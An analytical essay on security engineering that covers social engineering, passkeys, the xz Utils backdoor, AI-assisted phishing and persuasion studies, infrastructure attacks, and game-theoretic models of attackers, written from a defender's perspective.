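Even if every flaw in the hospital's server is patched, an attacker can still phone the help desk and claim to be a nurse who has lost her password. This is *social engineering*, getting into a system by deceiving or pressuring the people who use or run it. A defender can try to make those people harder to fool, which takes some understanding of them, or change the system so that a fooled person has nothing useful to give away, which looks more like engineering.

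### What the breach statistics count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning confirmed cases of data reaching someone unauthorized. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of them, and in 54% of the health care breaches.

The term covers much more than deception. It also includes a thief logging in with a stolen password, or an employee exposing data by mistake with no attacker involved. In the previous year's edition, credential abuse accounted for 32%, social engineering for 23%, errors for 14% and contact with malware for 7%, according to a breakdown reproduced by the security company DomainTools. These add up to 76%, more than the 60% total for that year, because one breach can involve several of them.

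Figures on how attackers first got in are more useful to a defender. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports them for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing without a live conversation | 16% | 6% |
| Deceiving someone in a live conversation | 6% | 11% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
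| Insiders | Left out | 6% |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, Verizon's live conversations include text messages and email threads, while Mandiant's figure is for voice phishing. By Mandiant's count, the four routes that involve people or their passwords add up to 32%, the same as software exploits. Stolen credentials matter more than their share of first steps suggests. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

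Attackers seem to be moving from email to phone calls. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing became the second most common way in. Voice phishing accounted for 23% of intrusions into cloud services, and exploits for 6%, according to SecurityWeek. A caller can respond to the victim's doubts, and Mandiant considers these attacks much harder for automated controls to stop.

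### Training people not to click

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Each of the 19,789 employees in the trial received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023.

The hospital assigned each employee at random to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. The other groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, in a general version or one adapted to the email that had fooled them. Random assignment matters because some emails are far more convincing than others: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Without a control group, a hospital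 that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could easily mistake the drop in clicks for an effect of its training.

Trained employees' click rate averaged only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. For the vacation email, the rate was 31.0% without training and about 30.8% with it. Ho and colleagues also found no relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and whether they clicked.

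One reason is that few people studied the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The trial took place at a single employer and counted clicks, not stolen passwords, so better training might achieve more. But it would have to achieve a great deal more, because an attacker needs only one success. If 100 employees each have a 1.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them does is

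1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%,

and that is for the least convincing email in the trial. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

### A login that a deceived person can't give away

A *passkey* replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. When a nurse sets one up, her phone or laptop creates a pair for that site alone. It keeps the private key, sends the public key to the site and records the site's address, such as hospital.example. Logging in then takes five steps:

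1. The hospital's server sends her browser a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking, and looks only for passkeys that belong to that address.
3. The nurse unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. Her device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the page's address.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

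Suppose the nurse follows a link to hospita1.example, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. The criminals who run this site have copied the hospital's login page perfectly, and they forward the real server's challenge to her browser. If the hospital used passwords and texted codes, she would type in both, and the criminals would log in with them seconds later. If it uses passkeys, her browser finds none for the fake address. Even if a faulty browser signed the challenge, the signature would cover the wrong address, and the server would reject it.

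The nurse is as easy to fool as before, but that no longer matters for this attack. A caller can't get the private key from her either, because she has never seen it. A thief who breaks into the server finds only public keys, which don't let anyone log in.

Companies have good evidence that this works. Google gave its more than 85,000 employees physical security keys, which check the site's address in much the same way, and said in 2018 that it had confirmed no account takeovers since. In 2022, criminals sent similar fake login pages to employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, and some employees at each entered their passwords. The criminals got into Twilio's systems and reached customer data, but they failed at Cloudflare, where logging in also required a hardware key. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, but the comparison is unusually direct.

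The protection depends on which other login methods the site accepts. If the hospital keeps passwords as a backup, the fake page can show a notice that passkeys are temporarily unavailable, with a field for the password. After the nurse logs in, malware on her laptop can also steal the *session cookie*, a token that keeps her logged in.

### What remains after passkeys

In April 2025, attackers broke into the British retailer Marks and Spencer by impersonating someone. The chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they had used that person's details and that their way in had also involved a third party. According to news reports, they had persuaded a help desk to reset a password. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated its lost profit at around £300 million, before insurance and other savings.

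Passkeys alone might not have prevented this, because a help desk that can reset a password can usually also register a new device. Mandiant describes a criminal group, overlapping with Scattered Spider, whose callers pose as employees and ask help desks to reset passwords and change login settings.

The help desk can't refuse all such requests, because if 3% of the hospital's 5,000 employees lose their devices each year, about three of them will need help every week. If the agents at the desk recognize 95% of impostors, an attacker who calls twenty times under different names has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of getting through at least once. Verizon points out that it is hard to train people whose job is to be helpful to stop being helpful when the caller is an attacker.

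The hospital could instead take the decision away from the agent. The table gives example rules for this route and three others that passkeys leave open.

| Route | What the attacker does | A rule that requires no judgment | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account recovery | Claims to have lost a device | Everyone registers two devices, and anyone who loses both comes in person | A nurse who loses both at home can't log in from there |
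| App permissions | Persuades a user to connect a malicious app | Only administrators can connect apps | Staff wait for useful apps |
| Payments | Sends new bank details in a supplier's name | A second person calls the number already on file, and new payees wait two days | Urgent payments arrive late |
| Insiders | Takes a job at the hospital or bribes an employee | Each account can open only the records its job requires | A nurse covering another ward lacks access |

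Attackers have used all of these routes. In one campaign that Mandiant investigated, callers persuaded employees to authorize the attackers' version of a legitimate application, which could then access the company's data. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A passkey would not have stopped the transfer, because the employee was allowed to make payments. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Koreans hired as IT workers, so their logins were genuine too.

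Rules like these also depend on people following them, and the British branch managers with the split cash machine keys did not. A ward manager who is supposed to confirm a nurse's identity in person may do it by phone on a busy night. An engineer could require the nurse's new device to be within a few centimeters of the manager's, but that would make recovery even harder.

### The patient contributor to xz Utils

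xz Utils is a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin, who had said he was struggling to keep up, gradually gave Jia Tan control over releases.

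In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a *backdoor*, a hidden way in. The malicious code was inside files that looked like test data for the compressor. A build script, which turns the source code into a working program, extracted the code and added it to the xz library. On some versions of Linux, the remote login program OpenSSH loaded that library, which let anyone with a particular private key run commands on the computer without logging in.

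Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The social engineering took more than two years and relied on Collin's exhaustion. But several defenses could have stopped or hindered the attack without anyone judging whether Jia Tan was sincere.

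With *reproducible builds*, independent people compile the same source code and check that the results are identical, byte for byte. This would not have been enough here, because the malicious script was already in the source archive that Jia Tan released, so everyone who compiled the archive would have reproduced the same backdoor. But the key part of the script was missing from the project's public repository, where others could follow each change. Building from the repository would have left the malicious code unused in the test files. Jia Tan could have responded by adding the script to the repository too, but more people might have seen it there.

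Separating privileges would have been more effective. OpenSSH didn't need the compressor to log anyone in. Some Linux distributors had connected OpenSSH to a system library so that OpenSSH could report when it had started, and that library loaded xz. If OpenSSH had sent this message another way, the backdoor could not have reached it. A compressor can also run in an isolated partition, like the camera software on DARPA's quadcopter, where it can only read its input and write its output. A malicious compressor could still alter the files it unpacks, so another program would have to check them against known hashes.

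Memory-safe languages would not have prevented the backdoor, because someone planted it deliberately. A proof that the compressor's code only compressed data would not have ruled it out either, unless the proof also covered the build script.

All these measures treat every contributor as a possible attacker. Applying them to the thousands of packages in a Linux system would take a lot of work, so someone has to decide where to start. Important projects with a single overworked maintainer would be a sensible place, but choosing them already uses a little knowledge of people.

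### Persuasion by AI

Jia Tan's approach took years of patience and a good sense of how to put pressure on a volunteer. AI could supply both with much less human effort.

AI-written phishing already works about as well as phishing by human experts. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Personalized emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help got 54% of their recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts. A generic phishing email got 12% to click. The sample was small, but the result suggests that criminals can now send everyone in the hospital a personalized message that once required an expert's time.

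Mandiant reports that real attackers use language models to write highly personalized messages and build rapport with victims, but it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

The best evidence on persuasion more broadly comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included championship debaters, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted participants' opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

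In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it produces information. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI might therefore have no advantage over a skilled human caller on the telephone, where nobody can take in 294 words in a second. But even then, a criminal could use AI to make thousands of calls at once, each as persuasive as an expert's.

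These experiments differed from phishing because the participants had agreed to talk to strangers, and giving away a few pence of a bonus is very different from giving away a password. The change in opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about politics but not about fraud, since a caller needs the help desk's cooperation for only a few minutes.

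Participants' sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. If people are that bad at noticing false claims, training employees to be suspicious of callers who seem dishonest will not help much. A passkey, by contrast, works the same way however persuasive the message is.

### How much psychology the defense needs

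The passkey protocol assumes an attacker who can show the user any page and learn anything she knows. This is a capability model, like the Dolev-Yao model, in which the attacker controls the network. A mind-free system given this model could design the protocol and prove that no copied login page can obtain a valid signature for the real site.

People learned from experience that users will type their passwords into fake pages, but they can state that lesson in one sentence and give it to the system as part of the threat model. The lesson also requires little psychology. Ho and colleagues measured how many employees clicked on each email without explaining why the one about vacation policy drew so many clicks. Their table of click rates is a behavior model, and it is enough to show that a login should not depend on everyone recognizing a fake.

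However, the assumption that users will do anything an attacker asks can't cover every task. A clerk who pays suppliers has to be able to send money, and no protocol can distinguish a payment she was tricked into from one she wanted to make. The hospital can limit the payment, delay it or ask a second person to approve it. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how often fraud happens and whether staff will tolerate the delay or work around it.

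A mind-free system would have the most trouble with account recovery. It could easily design a recovery process that keeps every impostor out, but the design wouldn't account for nurses who share workstations, leave their phones in lockers or keep both registered devices in the same bag. Hospital staff could supply some of these facts. The hospital could also test several recovery processes on randomly chosen groups of staff, as UC San Diego Health did with training, and hire testers to impersonate employees. It would then count how many nurses got back into their accounts within an hour and how many testers got in. The system could use those counts without modeling anyone's mind, but the testers would have to be good at inventing stories that a help desk believes.

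## Whether infrastructure built to survive accidents survives attackers

A hospital still needs electricity and water, however well it protects its accounts. Engineers made power and water systems reliable mainly by preparing for storms, worn-out parts and honest mistakes. Some of that preparation also limits what attackers can do. The rest is designed for parts that fail at random, but an attacker chooses which parts fail and when.

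### Bad luck and malice

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts two kinds of engineering. Most engineers program Murphy's computer, which suffers from what Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, calls "random errors and mistakes". Engineers who face an opponent program Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The flaw Lowe exploited in the 1978 authentication protocol, which Needham had helped design, had gone unnoticed for seventeen years.

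One of their examples is a prepaid electricity meter. Customers bought a token at a shop and put it in the meter at home. The designers protected the amount of money stored on the token but not the price per unit. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, a $10 token buys 50 kilowatt-hours, but if someone changes the price to a tenth of a cent, it buys 10,000. A dishonest customer could set a low price every time, whereas random damage to a token would rarely produce a valid one.

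### Backups that fail together

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails to start in 1% of power cuts. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one power cut in 10,000. But suppose both generators also accept commands from the same remote maintenance system. An attacker who gets into that system can stop both. If the chance that this happens during a power cut is *q*, the chance of losing both generators is

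q + (1 − q) × 0.0001.

If *q* is one in 200, that is about 0.51%, or 51 times the engineers' estimate. A third generator of the same kind would hardly reduce that total, just as extra hidden keys added little protection to Yudkowsky's password file.

One generator that staff can start only by hand would help more, because an attacker would then need someone inside the building as well as access to the maintenance system. A backup helps against an attacker only to the extent that disabling it takes extra work. An engineer can estimate that work from the wiring and the locks.

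### Which parts an attacker would remove

Grid operators usually require *N−1 security*, which means the grid can still meet all demand after any single component fails. But an attacker may disable several components, and some combinations do far more damage than others.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from networks, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured how each method changed the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. One of their model networks had links spread evenly. Another was *scale-free*, with a few hubs that had very many links and a large majority of nodes that had few.

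| Network | Nodes removed at random | Most connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Even model, 10,000 nodes | Paths lengthen steadily, and the network falls apart at about 28% | About the same |
| Scale-free model, 10,000 nodes | Losing 5% doesn't lengthen paths | Losing 5% doubles their length, and the network falls apart at about 18% |
| Internet, 6,209 nodes | Losing 2.5% doesn't lengthen paths | Losing 2.5% more than triples their length, and the network falls apart at about 3% |

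A scale-free network tolerates accidents but is fragile under attack because its connectivity depends heavily on a few nodes and very little on most others. In the network whose links are spread evenly, an attacker gains almost nothing by choosing which nodes to remove. The attacker in these simulations needs only a map of the network, so a system that doesn't model adversaries' minds could run them.

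However, a map of a power grid is not enough to predict how failures will spread. Electricity flows over all available routes according to Kirchhoff's laws, so the failure of one substation can overload a line far away. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated such cascades in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. The average blackout size was 20% when ten random nodes failed, 72% when the ten nodes carrying the most power failed, and 5% when the ten carrying the least failed. An earlier model that relied on the network's shape had predicted that attacks on lightly used nodes could cause disproportionately large failures.

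The number of generators that an attack cut off from customers also predicted the size of the blackout poorly, with a correlation of 0.48 across all simulations. A defender who relied on it could easily protect the wrong substations, but that error would come from misunderstanding the grid rather than the attackers.

### Planning for the most damaging attack

An attacker with ten bombs wouldn't necessarily choose the ten busiest substations, because some of them may back each other up. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, described a way to search for the worst combination. The authors worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and their *defender-attacker-defender model* has three moves:

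1. The defender chooses which parts to protect, within a budget.
2. The attacker sees this and destroys the unprotected parts whose loss would do the most harm, within a budget of its own.
3. The operator reroutes what is left to keep the harm as small as possible.

If *w* is the set of protected parts, *x* the attack and *y* the way the operator runs the damaged system, the defender solves

min over w, max over x, min over y of C(y),

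where C(y) is the cost of running the system, including the cost of unmet demand. The choice of *w* limits which attacks are possible, and *x* limits what the operator can do.

Brown and colleagues tried this on a standard test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight.

| Defense | Cost of the worst remaining attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
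| Protect the four lines in the worst attack, then the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines together | $421,028 |

Protecting the four most damaging targets first costs 28% more than the best plan, which includes only two of them. This result comes from a model that leaves out the attacker's psychology and assumes that the attacker has a perfect map and wants whatever hurts the defender most. Human attackers often choose less damaging plans, but with the same resources they can't do more damage than the model predicts.

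A defender who assumes that an attacker sees every defense can also overlook useful surprises. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues estimated that visible patrols, checkpoints and sensors would detect an infiltrator 11% of the time. Adding a hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised the estimate to 60%, though they expected infiltrators to learn about these eventually.

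### Computers that send false messages

Computer scientists make a similar worst-case assumption about machines. In a *Byzantine fault*, a computer may do anything, including sending different false messages to different computers. In 1980, as part of research on flight control, Pease, Shostak and Lamport worked out how many computers a group needs to reach agreement despite such faults. The name came later, from a story about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors.

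Suppose a water company has *n* computers that vote on whether to open a valve, and an attacker controls up to *f* of them. The honest computers can't wait for every vote, because the *f* bad ones may never send theirs. They have to decide after n − f votes. But the missing votes may belong to honest computers with slow connections, in which case *f* of the votes that arrived could be false. To be sure that honest votes are in the majority, the company needs

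(n − f) − f > f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

It therefore needs four computers to tolerate one that an attacker controls. If computers could only crash and never send false messages, three would be enough.

The rule covers both accidents and attacks, whatever the attacker is thinking. But it depends on *f*. If all four computers share a flaw or a password, they can all fail at once, like the hospital's generators, and the vote won't protect the system.

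### Who decides how strong the attacker is

Both methods replace the attacker's psychology with a budget, such as four power lines or *f* computers. Defenders still have to choose that budget. In one example, Brown and colleagues suppose intelligence reports reveal how many squads terrorists can form. In another, they suggest it may be "appropriately conservative" to assume terrorists can't strike more than ten substations in a region at once. Even an attack within that limit could be severe. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a federal analysis in which losing nine key substations on a hot summer day could black out the whole country.

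Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of budgets. A mind-free system could do this and show how much protection each level of attack would require, but people would still have to choose which level to defend against.

In the nuclear industry, regulators make that choice. A *design basis threat* describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may use automatic weapons, vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. Willingness to die is a mental trait, but it matters to an engineer only because such attackers don't need an escape route. The assumed number of attackers is secret. Plants don't have to be designed to withstand attacks by an enemy state, since the government treats defense against those as its own responsibility.

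A regulator may be tempted to describe an attacker that plants can afford to defeat. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the commission's process made changes appear to be based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself. The temptation resembles the moral hazard that Murray and van Oorschot saw in security proofs.

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems, lets owners choose among four security levels.

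| Level | Type of violation | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate, with sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate, with sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

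An attacker's resources and skills belong in a capability model, but motivation would first have to be translated into a capability. A person could do this by stating how many months the attacker will keep trying. A system that doesn't model minds could then design for that level. It would have more trouble deciding whether a small waterworks needs level 2 or level 4, because that depends on who might want to attack it.

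### The dispute over multiplying probabilities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials had thousands of possible targets to protect and could not plan for the worst at each one. Several of their methods ranked targets with the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such methods can direct money to the wrong places. One reason is that the factors may depend on each other.

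Suppose the alarm at substation A works only every other week, and intruders succeed only when it is off, so its average vulnerability is 50%. At substation B, intruders succeed 70% of the time in any week. If each substation has a 20% chance of being attacked per week, the formula gives a weekly risk of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for A and 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% for B. But if the intruder at A watches the alarm and comes only when it is off, every attack there succeeds, and A's true risk is 20%, which is higher than B's. The formula would be correct if vulnerability meant the chance of success in the weeks the intruder chooses, but an inspector who tests the alarm on random days measures the average over all weeks.

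Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defense, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They conceded that terrorists, unlike nature, may adapt to defenses, and suggested game theory as an additional tool. But they considered expected losses a useful first indicator. They argued that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that in this respect terrorism doesn't differ fundamentally from natural disasters.

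Brown and Cox (2011) replied to that last claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They wrote that an attacker's choice depends on what the attacker knows, which may differ from what the defender knows. In their example, an attack on one port has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on another has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000.

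If the attacker has no further information, the second port is the obvious target. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether that attack would work, and switch to the first port if it wouldn't. Their numbers give these expected deaths:

| Defense | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate the second port |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the second port heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
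| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which column applies can protect both, because that plan has the smaller worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of *robust optimization*, in which the defender considers a range of attack probabilities instead of just one.

Their example shows that a single probability can mislead, which is enough to refute the claim that attackers are no different from storms, but it doesn't show that estimates are useless. Officials dividing money among ports, dams and power lines can't protect all of them even lightly, and robust planning gives them little guidance if the range of probabilities is too wide. The example also requires less knowledge of attackers' minds than one might expect, because the answer depends on whether the attacker can investigate the port, which is a capability.

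### Three attacks and an accident

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while the control room screens showed normal readings. Engineers who prepare for accidents expect a broken sensor to disagree with the others, but malware that controls the whole display can make all the readings agree. A separate vibration sensor, wired to its own alarm, could have revealed the problem. To think of adding one, an engineer needs to assume only that an attacker can make the screens show anything.

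In April 2013, someone cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then fired more than 100 rifle rounds at it, disabling 17 transformers. Operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, although repairs took almost a month. Spare capacity meant for accidents was enough against this attack, which disabled only one substation. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, but a wall that blocks the view of the transformers helps protect them whatever the motive.

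On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how they reached devices that still had their default passwords, then corrupted the software or deleted files. The farms kept generating power but lost contact with the grid operator. Unlike a storm, the attackers also tried to slow repairs by changing passwords and network addresses.

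The attackers also targeted two heat and power plants. At the larger one, security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's data. At the other, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, the attackers shut down a steam turbine, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The operators' quick response kept the heat on. The attackers got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska believes nobody had used this route in a real attack before.

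Past behavior would have been a poor guide to this attack. CERT Polska attributed it to a group known for its interest in the energy sector but not publicly known to have destroyed anything, as Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* notes. Other security companies suspect a different Russian group, according to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*. Whichever group was responsible, the farms needed new passwords and a second login step. These measures are cheap, and they were missing at sites attacked by hackers who probably worked for a state, so a defender can't assume that skilled attackers will use only sophisticated means.

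Spain and Portugal had lost power eight months earlier without an attacker. The chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said nothing in its findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the system had been N−1 secure all morning, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single component.

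ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the collapse on 28 April 2025 to rising voltage. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, three groups of generators producing about 2,000 megawatts in total disconnected. Many of the generators had been absorbing *reactive power*, which helps hold voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered more disconnections. Automatic systems began to disconnect customers, which can correct a shortage of power but not excess voltage. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but operators had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

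The generators failed together because they all reacted to the same voltage, much as both of the hospital's generators would respond to the same intruder's commands. N−1 security didn't prevent this because it covers the loss of one component, not a chain of reactions. The simulations by Hines and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues would have missed it too, because their simplified power-flow equations hold voltage constant. A system with a more complete model of the grid could search for such chains regardless of whether a fault or an intruder would start them.

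An intruder who controlled enough generators might be able to destabilize the grid deliberately. The Polish attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at 30 farms, but CERT Polska cites analyses showing that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilized the grid. An engineer could find out how many more farms that would take, and how many have the same passwords, without knowing who the attackers were.

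## Whether modeling how attackers think beats planning for the worst

Suppose a museum guard protects two rooms, one with a painting worth 10 and one with a vase worth 4, but can be in only one room at a time. A thief enters one room and succeeds if the guard is in the other. If the guard spends a share *c* of the time with the painting, the expected loss is

10 × (1 − c) if the thief goes for the painting, and 4 × c if the thief goes for the vase.

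The two expected losses are equal when c = 5/7. The guard then expects to lose 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever room the thief picks, and any other split makes one of the two losses larger. Engineers use this kind of worst-case planning to decide which power lines to protect.

A guard who knows that the thief always goes for the painting can stay beside it and lose nothing. The guard doesn't have to be certain, because guarding the painting is better on average than guarding the vase as long as the thief chooses the painting more than 2/7 of the time. But a thief who notices the guard's habit can take the vase instead, and the guard then loses 4.

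### Predicting an attacker's mistakes

Guards often know something about what thieves want. Suppose the painting is so famous that a thief could sell it for only 2, while the vase would still bring 4. The thief watches the guard's schedule before choosing. If the guard spends slightly more than a third of the time with the painting, the thief does better to go for the vase, and the guard expects to lose only about 1.33. But if the thief miscalculates and goes for the painting, the guard's expected loss is 6.67.

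*Quantal response* is a model of such mistakes. It assumes that people usually choose good options but sometimes choose worse ones, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that an attacker chooses target *t* is

q(t) = e^(λU(t)) / Σ e^(λU(s)),

where U(t) is the attacker's expected gain from target *t* and the sum covers every target *s*. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, estimated λ at 0.77 for people playing an online security game. Against a thief with that λ, the museum guard should spend about 62% of the time with the painting.

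Nguyen and colleagues doubted that people really calculate expected gains. In their version, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), a simple weighted sum replaces U(t):

Û(t) = w₁x(t) + w₂R(t) + w₃P(t).

Here x(t) is the probability that a guard is at the target, R(t) is the attacker's reward for succeeding and P(t) is the negative penalty for getting caught. They estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from the choices of 33 players. With these weights, raising a target's coverage by ten percentage points cuts its chance of attack, relative to the other targets, to e^(−0.985), or about 37%, of what it was. The attacker's reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to cancel that.

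The cut is the same whether the target is worth 1 point or 10, although an attacker who calculated expected gains would care more about a guard where more was at stake. But SUQR predicted people's choices better than the standard model did. When Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 other versions of the game, the standard model's predictions were statistically compatible with players' choices in 8% of them, and SUQR's in 51%.

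Despite its name, SUQR is a behavior model with almost no psychology in it, because its three weights describe which targets people choose but not why.

### Limiting the damage from mistakes

Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), proposed a method called MATCH that doesn't predict how often attackers make mistakes. It assumes that the attacker will probably choose the best target, but it limits what any other choice can cost the defender:

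defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's own loss from the mistake.

If β is 1, a thief who gives up one point by choosing badly can make the guard lose at most one point more than planned. If β is 0, the defender allows no extra loss, which gives the worst-case plan. A very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker. The table applies each method to the museum.

| Guard's plan | Time with the painting | Loss if the thief picks the vase | Loss if the thief picks the painting |
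|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfectly rational thief | Just over 33% | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| MATCH with β = 1 | 60% | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| Quantal response with λ = 0.77 | 62% | 2.48 | 3.80 |
| Worst case | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |

MATCH and quantal response give nearly the same plan here. Both depend on knowing that the thief can sell the vase for more than the painting, a fact the worst-case plan does not use. MATCH therefore avoids modeling how attackers make decisions, but the defender still needs to know what they want.

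### Tests with human attackers

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a defense based on quantal response in a game with eight gates and three guards. They recruited 363 people online to play 8,823 games as attackers. Before choosing a gate, players saw each gate's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded. They started with $1.50 and could win or lose 15 cents for each point in a sample of their games.

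In 100 settings with different rewards and penalties, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6. People's choices were incompatible with the quantal response model's predictions in 83 of the settings. Pita and colleagues then took 15 of the settings where MATCH had done better and estimated λ separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value that suits one setting can be badly wrong in another. MATCH still did better in eight of these settings and no worse in the other seven.

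A year later, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the result by replacing quantal response with SUQR. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. Milind Tambe and Sarit Kraus worked on both papers. In the table, a defense counts as better only if the difference was statistically significant.

| Defense compared with MATCH | Settings | Attacker model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
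|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, online players | 100 | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SUQR, online players | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR, intelligence experts | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR, 24 targets, old weights | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, 24 targets, new weights | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online players, with a λ of 0.91, and SUQR's advantage over MATCH was smaller against them. Still, the SUQR defense did better against them than a defense that assumed perfect rationality in all 22 settings, and significantly better in 19.

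SUQR's lead over MATCH also shrank when Nguyen and colleagues improved MATCH. They used SUQR's formula to measure the attacker's losses in MATCH and used the model to help choose β. SUQR then did significantly better in five settings and worse in three. Much of the benefit seems to come from an accurate formula for what attackers find attractive, which a cautious defense can also use.

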